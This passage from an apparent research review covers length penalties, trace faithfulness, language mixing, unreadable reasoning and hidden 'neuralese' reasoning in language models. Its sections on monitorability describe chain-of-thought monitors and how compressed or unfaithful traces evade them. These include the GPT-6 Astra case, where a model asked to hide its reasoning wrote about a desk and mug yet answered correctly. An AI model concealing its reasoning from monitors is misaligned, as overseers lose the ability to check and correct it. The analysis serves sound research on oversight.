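The effect is much larger on easy questions. Suppose all four responses are correct, two with 40 tokens and two with 900. Their rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO now treats a long correct response exactly as it would treat a wrong one. Making *w* a hundred times smaller would leave the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward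 brevity on questions it has mastered, which is where overthinking is worst. Developers using GRPO can't soften this pressure just by choosing a small weight.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a length penalty for a different purpose, which is to reduce noise in training. The paper reports that treating every response that hit the token limit as a failure added noise, because some of those responses contained sound reasoning that had been cut off. It replaces that abrupt failure with a gradual penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer, normally worth +1, is worth 0.5 at 18,432 tokens. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%. It does not reduce overthinking on easy questions, since a 901-token answer to "2 plus 3" is far below the threshold.

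Penalties that apply at every length can reduce accuracy. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RPO*, multiplied the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01(\bar{\ell}-|o_i|)}}$$

where ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and kept the result between 0.5 and 1. A correct response 100 tokens shorter than average gets 0.73, and one of average length or longer gets 0.5. Adding this to ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 49.1% to 47.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 65.6% to 63.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The limits may be partly to blame. Read literally, the formula also lifts a wrong answer from 0 to 0.5, the same reward as a long correct one. The penalty did raise accuracy in Yi and colleagues' own method, in which the model completes partly written traces and responses to a question differ less.

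How a penalty is distributed over the trace also affects accuracy and length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Penalizing every step by a fixed amount sharply reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because hard problems need many steps. Dividing a fixed total penalty evenly among the steps avoided this and gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. The paper's own method, which penalizes some steps more than others, matched that accuracy while cutting the average trace from 4,676 tokens to 3,486.

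S-GRPO, a method described in the survey *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), trains the model more directly to decide when to stop. It inserts an instruction to finish at several points in a single trace and rewards correct answers more the earlier they come. This resembles using Caldarella and colleagues' test as a training signal. Because only correct answers earn the extra reward, the model has no incentive to stop before it can solve the problem.

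### What shorter traces leave out

Shortening traces may lower accuracy, and it may also remove the explanations that make a trace useful to someone checking the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using the Kimi penalty, a hard token limit, or a target length stated in the prompt. They then asked other models to predict how each trained model would answer a question, with and without seeing its trace on a similar question. The more the trace improved the predictions, the more faithful they considered it.

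Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent, not because text was missing from their traces. They gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation could make those answers predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly improved their faithfulness.

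One of the failures would be easy to miss when reading the traces. Before training, Olmo3-7B-Think predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed that rule.

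Lewis-Lim et al. also gave the models misleading hints, such as a remark that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis, and asked a monitor to detect the hints' influence from the trace alone. The monitor did about as well on most of the shortened traces as on the originals, perhaps because a model can acknowledge a hint in one sentence. It did worse when training had compressed the traces very heavily. The decline depended on how much shorter a model's traces had become, and some models with fairly long traces were harder to monitor than others with shorter ones.

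In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a length penalty and found a small but steady decline in the scores of its traces. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4, based on how fully they covered the reasoning behind the answer and how easily a human could follow them. On the hardest GPQA questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on AIME, from 3.87 to 3.63. Anwar and colleagues attribute the decline to missing reasoning, although shorthand in the remaining text could also have lowered the combined score. The traces were still mostly complete and readable after 200 steps, but the scores had not levelled off when training stopped.

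## Language mixing in reasoning traces

Even a complete, fairly short trace can be hard to follow if it changes language partway through. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview. Asked in Chinese to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model wrote in Chinese that the usual formula needs care when *x* is 0, "因为除法会undefined" ("because the division becomes undefined"). A few lines later it wrote in English, "since x = 0 and y = 3, which is positive y-axis", then returned to Chinese and got the right answer.

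Language mixing is the use of more than one language in a trace, or of a language other than the prompt's. A model may insert foreign words and sentences, as QwQ did, or it may reason entirely in English when the question was in Ukrainian.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure of language mixing is the share of words in the expected language, usually after removing equations, which belong to no particular language. Li and colleagues also count the switches between languages, because the share doesn't capture how the languages alternate. A 1,000-word Chinese trace with 50 English words scores 95% whether those words form one paragraph or 50 separate interruptions.

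Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, identify the language of each line and compute the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of language *k*. If half the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, the entropy is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. It is zero if every line is in the same language, even if the question was in a different one. Wang and colleagues also describe averaging the shares over a whole dataset before taking the entropy. This gives a model that writes half its traces entirely in English and half in French the same score as one that mixes the two evenly in every trace.

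*AdaMame* (2026) points out that earlier work often used an even coarser measure, recording only the main language of each trace, so a trace could switch languages heavily and still get a perfect consistency score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, had people label every sentence in about 150 traces per condition, because a ratio for the whole trace can miss a passage in another language in the middle.

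### R1-Zero and the language consistency reward

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained mostly on text in those two languages. The reinforcement learning questions were also all in Chinese or English. This explains which languages R1-Zero mixed, but not why it didn't keep to one. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not favor reasoning in a single language.

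For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

A 500-word trace written for an English question, with 460 words in English and 40 in Chinese, gets a language reward of 460/500, or 0.92. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards, so if the answer is correct, the total is 1.92 (leaving out the reward for format). An all-English trace gets 2 if its answer is correct. If its answer is wrong, it gets 1, the same as an all-Chinese trace with a correct answer.

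The effect on training depends on the other traces in the group. With one correct English trace, one correct mixed trace and two wrong English ones, the GRPO advantages are +1.08, +0.92, −1.00 and −1.00, so correctness still accounts for most of the difference. If all four answers are correct and two of the traces are mixed, the advantages are +1 for the English traces and −1 for the mixed ones, because normalization amplifies the language difference as it does the length penalty.

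DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of several smaller "distilled" models that it had fine-tuned on traces from R1's development. Language consistency fell steadily during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, maths results were comparable and coding results were slightly worse.

The fall in consistency during reinforcement learning is strong evidence that cold-start data alone does not prevent language mixing. This model had seen the same cold-start data as R1. To prepare that data, DeepSeek had filtered out R1-Zero traces with mixed languages, then prompted DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

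The slight loss in coding is much weaker evidence that mixing helps a model reason, although Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite it as such. Performance in maths didn't fall. The language reward also takes up part of the training signal, so it could lower accuracy slightly even if mixing were useless.

Cruder language rewards are easier to exploit. M-Thinker gives each response an all-or-nothing language score and adds a reward from a stronger judge model for the quality of the reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the resulting traces often contained many Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. In *AdaMame*'s tests, models trained with M-Thinker switched languages in more than twice as many traces as models trained with *AdaMame*'s method. DeepSeek's reward is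 harder to exploit this way because every foreign word lowers it.

### Does reinforcement learning cause the mixing?

Li and colleagues compared models from different stages of training on the MATH-500 problems, in Chinese and in English. These are the results for the Chinese versions:

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
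| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifier rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifier rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifier rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
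| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifier rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

None of the models trained with verifier rewards switched languages on more than 0.6% of the English versions of the problems. Nearly all the mixing was English appearing in Chinese traces.

Li and colleagues conclude that the RLVR stage triggers language mixing. They suggest that training on human preferences had suppressed it by rewarding text in a single language. If so, learned reward models limited a kind of drift that verifiers that check only the final answer allow.

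Li and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in their fine-tuning. Another reason for caution is that only one pair of models in the table, DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, differs by verifier-based training alone, and in that pair the share of problems with a switch fell from 32.2% to 10.9%. Li and colleagues reasonably discount the base model because it rambled and often failed to stop, but without it the table has no comparison that isolates the effect of verifier-based training.

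R1-Zero also mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled at random. The comparison also depends on the measure used. R1 switched languages far more often, but R1-Zero wrote about twice as much of its text outside Chinese, so R1 was more consistent by the measure in DeepSeek's reward.

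In a second experiment, Li and colleagues took versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model saved at several points in a GRPO run and gave each one English maths problems to answer. They compared mixed-language and single-language responses within the same groups.

| Training step | Responses that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|
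| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Mixed-language responses scored higher up to step 800, so GRPO would have reinforced them whether or not the mixing itself helped. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, but this probably means little. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each step had 64 responses and that only nine at step 1,200 were in a single language.

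Selecting for a style associated with correct answers explains only part of the rise. If we treat the scores at step 0 as accuracy rates on a single question, correct mixed responses make up 0.25 × 0.438, or 11%, of all responses, and correct single-language responses make up 0.75 × 0.281, or 21%. An ideal training run would preserve that ratio and end with about 34% mixed responses, not 100%. Either mixed responses became more accurate during training, as the scores up to step 800 suggest, or the algorithm amplified whichever style scored higher. The starting figure of 25% is also odd, because two larger distilled R1 models never mixed languages on English problems in the comparison of stages.

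The clearest evidence that verifier rewards can change a trace's language comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). It trained small models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, translated into five languages. These are some of the results on the translated test set:

| Model and language | Accuracy before → after | Words in the target language before → after |
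|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

Llama's reasoning switched from Ukrainian to English, and Qwen's switched away from Thai. The paper calls this "cross-lingual collapse" and explains that the model occasionally samples responses with English reasoning, those responses succeed more often, and each success makes English more likely. This is another example of selection, but here the entire trace changes language.

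The paper also describes a trade-off between accuracy and keeping to the target language. Qwen's results fit this, since it gained 32 points in Thai, where it switched languages, and only 5 in Ukrainian, where it didn't. Llama's results fit less well, because it gained 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, almost as much as the 17 it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English.

Training on harder problems made a switch to English more likely. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean on the test set. When the training data also included harder problems, it wrote only 14.5% in Korean, and its accuracy was 47.5% instead of 43.1%. The harder problems may have improved accuracy by themselves, so the switch to English did not necessarily cause the gain.

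### Making a model keep to one language

Preventing language mixing tests more directly whether it helps. Li and colleagues blocked all English words, but not mathematical notation, while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on 118 fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model was better at Gaokao-style problems in Chinese but tended to switch to English anyway.

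They then tested individual switches by generating the rest of the response with and without each one. In the test portion of their MATH-500 data, 79% of 2,144 switches, some of which the researchers had forced, did not change whether the answer was correct, while 11% helped and 10% did harm. The slight surplus of helpful switches could add up over a trace with several switches, which would fit the 5.6-point loss. A small classifier trained to block harmful switches and add helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. These modest gains varied a good deal between test splits.

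Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of languages, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The finished R1 still mixed languages despite the consistency reward. The entropy of the language mix was 0.02 for English puzzles and 0.08 for Chinese ones, but 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. Harder puzzles generally produced more mixing.

The distilled models mixed languages more than the models they were fine-tuned from. Average entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.17 to 0.26 for a 32-billion-parameter one, and from 0.07 to 0.23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Mixing increased even though DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the training data. It made these models by supervised fine-tuning, without a further stage of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the data was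 mostly in English and Chinese, so the models learned to reason in those languages even when the question was in another.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the trace to one script by blocking characters from all others. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, forcing the model to reason in Latin or Chinese characters greatly improved accuracy over letting it choose. For Hindi, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. The question's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese, the native script did about as well as free choice, and a mismatched script did worse.

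These gains came from restricting the model to one script, and allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one. So the benefit seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well rather than from alternating between languages.

Blocking characters only after training means the model may never have learned to reason under that restriction. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, avoided this by training nine models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason either in English or in the language of the question. The language reward was worth half as much as a correct answer, and a model received it only when the answer was correct. This removes the tie in DeepSeek's version, where a correct answer in the wrong language earned the same reward as a wrong answer in the right one.

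Reasoning in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. This suggests that much of the penalty for reasoning in other languages comes from lack of training. But the method works by reinforcing traces in the target language, so Dobler and colleagues used it only where these made up at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces. They also had no version without a language reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done if they could mix languages freely.

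### Drift, adaptation or ordinary code-switching

Inserting English into a Chinese trace looks mostly like drift. Removing a switch usually left the result unchanged, and DeepSeek's reward kept the languages apart without hurting maths. The loss on MATH-500 suggests that a minority of switches were useful. Reasoning in English about a Hindi or Swahili question is better described as adaptation, because these models reason better in English. That advantage depends on what the models learned in training, and more training in the other language can make reasoning in English largely unnecessary.

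Work from 2026 supports distinguishing useful language mixing from other mixing. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for traces mainly in English as for traces mainly in the prompt's language. Among mixed traces, a more even balance of languages and accurate word choice were associated with correct answers, while frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. *x1* (2026) found slightly larger net gains on questions where its training had increased mixing than on those where it had reduced mixing, but the gains were under one percentage point. Both results are correlational. Frequent switching may not cause wrong answers, since models may switch more often on questions they are likely to get wrong anyway.

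Sullivan and Koller hesitated to call language mixing drift because it resembles code-switching, the way bilingual people switch between languages. The resemblance holds in some cases. Li and colleagues found that QwQ often switched languages to use a technical term or a more precise phrase. The English word "undefined" takes the model one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two. Lin and Jurgens found models quoting the question in its original language and translating it into one they were stronger in, much as people fall back on the language they know better.

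In other respects, the models mixed languages differently from people. Lin and Jurgens expected mixing between related or neighbouring languages, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often produced traces mainly in Chinese. Traces with more fluent switching were also slightly less likely to reach the right answer. QwQ sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

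Even if models mixed languages exactly as bilingual people do, that wouldn't settle whether mixing is drift in the sense used here, since people also have speech habits that their tasks don't require. The resemblance matters more for legibility. A reader who knows both languages, or has a good translator, can follow most mixed traces, provided the words keep their usual meanings.

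## Unreadable reasoning and its causes

Translation can help readers follow a trace that switches between Chinese and English, but not one whose English words have lost their usual meanings. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers disagree about why such text appears and whether it helps the model.

### Legible to whom?

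Legibility is how well a reader can follow a trace, so it depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that earlier papers defined it inconsistently. Some asked people whether they could interpret a trace. Others used an AI judge as a stand-in for human readers, which is cheaper but may overstate legibility, since a strong model might understand text that a person or a small monitoring model could not.

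Roytburg and colleagues use weaker models as readers. They show a small model the first part of a trace, let it continue the reasoning, and check whether it gets the right answer. They repeat this with longer parts of the trace and average the results. If the small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after all of it, the score is 50%. Because a trace can score high just by giving the answer away early, they also computed scores using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed similar.

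Roytburg and colleagues scored about 84,000 traces from 12 open models and concluded that the most accurate and most concise models wrote the least helpful traces. This conclusion seems too strong. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and ranked 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but ranking the 12 models by their overall results gives only about −0.17, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

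A trace can be legible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an extreme example. Testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to reason about the question in its trace. GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace was easy to read but didn't show how the model found the answer.

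Causal importance is a separate property: how much a passage changes what the model goes on to do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures it by generating 50 continuations from each point in a trace and counting how many reach the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance of reaching that answer didn't change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, though the two sentences look equally important to a reader. AI judges that saw only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements.

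Jose found that deleting unreadable passages lowered accuracy, which is evidence that some of them were useful to the model, even though no human could explain how.

### From R1-Zero to the models of 2026

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's traces as hard to read even apart from the language mixing. Jose had an AI judge rate traces from several models, with higher scores for less legible traces. R1-Zero got 4.59, DeepSeek-R1 got 4.30, and Alibaba's QwQ got 3.78. The small gap between R1-Zero and R1 is surprising because DeepSeek trained R1 partly to make its traces easier to read. Some people who have read many R1 traces say they are nearly always clear and doubt that the score reflects what the model normally writes.

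The evidence on o3 is stronger because it includes word counts. In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than when it took tests for scheming, so they can't simply be a way of hiding bad intentions.

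One of the paper's authors has since reported that the repetition seems to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training o3 for capability. Before safety training, the model did not repeat words this extremely, but it did use existing terms in new senses. The two problems may have separate causes.

The GPT-5 passage that METR published, with its stray quotation marks and "Ear illusions", ends with "Now final code steps", so the model apparently returned to the task directly after the gibberish. METR's excerpts from a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contain similar vocabulary. The later models may have inherited this vocabulary from o3, if OpenAI trained them on its traces, but this is a guess. Apollo also found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words usually made sense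 in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

Evaluators tend to publish excerpts because they are strange, so excerpts don't show how common such text is. Reports from 2026 also vary a lot in severity. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Panfilov and colleagues that found unreadable text in the traces of frontier models. They also discuss "Claudish", the users' name for the house style of Anthropic's Claude models. Their example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Users have built translators for Claudish. It is irritating but far less severe than "Ear illusions", and much of the complaint concerns text written for users rather than traces.

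### What answer-only rewards permit

Sullivan and Koller give a theoretical reason to expect language drift, which they define as a model's divergence from human language. Their first theorem states that this drift can grow without limit while the reward for correct answers never falls.

The proof starts from any model π₀ and builds a sequence of new ones:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

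Here π\* always writes the same trace, the one a human would be least likely to write, and then gives the correct answer. As *n* grows, the mixture relies more on π\* and less on the original model. The probability of every other response is divided by *n* + 1, which adds about log(*n* + 1) to the drift. If the original model is right 10% of the time, the sequence looks like this:

| *n* | Accuracy | Added drift |
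|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.7 |
| 9 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 999 | 99.91% | 6.9 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 13.8 |

Between the last two rows, the added drift doubles, but accuracy rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reward allows this drift but hardly encourages the later part.

The second theorem covers supervised fine-tuning on example traces. If the model's fit to the examples never gets worse, its drift can't exceed a fixed limit, because moving far from the examples would raise the training loss.

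This difference is real in principle, but the ceiling in the proof can be enormous. It is at least roughly the largest ratio between how often humans write a trace and how often the source of the examples would. If humans write some trace one time in a thousand and the source would write it one time in a trillion, the ceiling is at least about a billion. By comparison, Model A in the earlier example had a drift of only 20.7, even though it nearly always phrased a proof the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that imitation keeps drift small in practice, and it doesn't help if the examples themselves are unreadable.

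Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning permits drift but does not by itself cause it, so something else must push the language away from English. They accept that a particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. Their model of reinforcement learning includes any sequence of policies whose expected reward doesn't fall, even if no real algorithm would produce it. They also cite a 2026 paper, *RL's Razor*, which argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

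They suggest that the pressure toward unreadable reasoning comes from tasks the base model can't already solve. When it can solve a problem, training only has to make its existing good behaviour more frequent. Otherwise the model has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

### The GSM8K experiment

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning (the DAPO version of GRPO) and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. After finding good settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

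They then cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-trained models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, read each partial trace and guessed what answer it was leading to. The readers did not see the question, so they couldn't solve it themselves. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

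| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Base model, first of several answers correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

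A negative difference means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. The difference was negative for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen.

The reward counted only the last answer, so Qwen could make about two-thirds of its gain just by learning to stop after its first answer instead of inventing more questions. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve problems they had rarely solved before. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises only when the task is new to the model.

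The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only three models, and only one of them is on the "familiar task" side. Qwen was also larger, had different pretraining and ended up far more accurate. Any of these differences could explain why its traces stayed clear. A better test would give the same model some tasks it could already do and some it couldn't.

The comparison also lacks a measurement of the base models' legibility. The negative differences could therefore have arisen because fine-tuning on tidy worked solutions made Llama's and Gemma's traces easier to follow, while reinforcement learning left them largely unchanged.

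The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because each difference is an area under a curve and the scale of the horizontal axis is unclear. With sibling models as the readers, Qwen's difference was 0.56. That would be nearly impossible on an axis from 0 to 1, since readers can guess very little from the early part of a trace, so the calculation probably counts each tenth of the trace as one unit. If so, Llama's −0.24 means that readers matched its answer about 3 percentage points less often, averaged over the cut-off points.

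The sample traces support the modest claim that reasoning can stay easy to read while its terms or logic go wrong. One question asked what a dog's grooming cost after a 30% discount on $100. Llama wrote that the total cost of *the dog* was $100, took off $30 and concluded that the grooming cost $70. In another problem, Lily had made 50 friends and Amy 20 more than that. Gemma correctly gave Amy 70, but then gave Lily 50 + 50 = 100 and added 100 + 20 to get 120, which is the right total. A verifier would give both traces full marks. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that these small models produce nothing close to the gibberish in some frontier traces.

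Swapping a reasoning trace for one of similar length from another question greatly reduced the probability of the original answer in nearly every model, so these models were using what they wrote.

In the version with sibling readers, models trained with the same method but different seeds read the partial traces. For Llama and Gemma, traces were less intelligible between reinforcement learning siblings than between fine-tuned siblings. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, and warn that a model trained on the same data may still be a poor monitor. The warning is sensible, but the fine-tuned siblings had all learned to imitate the same solutions, so it isn't surprising that their traces were more intelligible to each other.

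### Why do traces become unreadable?

One popular explanation is that models invent shorthand because it is efficient. Developers often penalise long traces, and ordinary English is wordy. Models can also read text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues in which prompting alone got models to compress text into a form illegible to humans, with little loss for the models reading it.

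A sceptic tested this explanation on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers had penalised length, using puzzles about the order of events, each named after an animal. As its traces went on, the model dropped verbs, left out spaces and abbreviated the animals' names. But the abbreviations often saved no tokens. For example, "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, three more than it would have taken with the words written out.

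The sceptic concluded that the model was imitating the hurried notes people write when they work through a problem. Some of the Chinese in these traces also suggests imitation. One model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). Language models don't type, but people typing phonetically can easily make this mistake because the last characters sound the same.

This is good evidence against a newly invented code, at least in DeepSeek's case. It doesn't fully rule out pressure to be brief. Notes are usually shorter than polished prose, so a length penalty could favour the whole style, including abbreviations that save nothing. But pressure to be brief doesn't explain o3's traces, because repeating "disclaim" doesn't make them shorter.

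Others think the strange text is left over from training. Because GRPO credits every token in a successful response equally, a useless phrase can persist as long as it does no harm. Repetition fits this explanation well. In one trace, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, and the last dozen repeats probably added nothing.

Jose's deletion experiment is the main evidence on the other side. It isn't conclusive, because the model has to continue from an edited trace unlike anything it would have written, which could lower accuracy even if the deleted passage was useless. Du and colleagues' method would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could generate continuations from just before and just after the strange passage and see whether the chance of a correct answer changes.

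The third explanation is that nothing keeps the trace in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller hold a version of this view, as does the researcher on the anti-scheming paper who described o3's earlier traces. People's private notes often make little sense to anyone else, and languages diverge when their speakers lose contact. Conversation forces people to stay understandable, but a model rewarded only for its final answers has no such constraint.

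Critics of this view argue that most reasoning models are fairly readable. They have read traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Gemini and others, and found nothing as strange as o3's, even in more capable models. They suspect that o3's traces resulted from a bad starting point or a flawed training set-up. They think a model that begins reinforcement learning with clear traces will mostly keep them clear.

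Supporters reply that the readable traces may result from training applied to the traces themselves. Anthropic, the most discussed case, has said that it directly supervised its models' traces during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 generation. Later models started from traces written by the earlier ones, and Anthropic accidentally let graders see the traces of several recent models in some training episodes. Claude's clear English is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the reward covers only the answer. For many other developers, outsiders don't know what training the traces received.

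This reply is fair, but if hidden training can explain any readable model, no finished model could count as evidence against the theory. Training a trace also doesn't reliably improve it, since o3's safety training apparently made its traces worse. To settle the question, a developer would need to publish traces from many points in a run, along with a record of every stage that affected their wording.

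Lack of pressure towards English seems very likely to be one cause of unreadable reasoning, but it can't be the only one. It explains how a model could start overusing "overshadow" without losing reward, but not why the word spread. The spread must have come from chance, a link with correct answers, a quirk of the algorithm or some real use for the word. The change would count as drift in every case except the last.

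### Reasoning that is never written down

All of these traces exist as text, so researchers can count the words, delete them or ask another model to read them. A different worry came up in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth that would make it reveal less of its thinking. A model that uses recurrent depth is called a looped transformer.

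An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once to produce each token. A looped model sends the result back through some of the same layers before it produces the token. Using 32 layers twice gives as many steps in sequence as using 64 layers once, with half as many layers to store. Each pass produces long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and reasoning that happens entirely in this form is nicknamed "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model that can do more "in its head" has less need to write notes to itself.

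Astra still writes traces, so it is not a neuralese model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that its computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds this reassuring, and adds that looped transformers like those in published research carry no extra hidden memory from one token to the next, so the unwritten reasoning must fit into the steps before each token.

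A factor of two may still matter. The same post cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without a trace. On that estimate, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long. Repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and the estimate is uncertain, so six times is closer to an upper guess.

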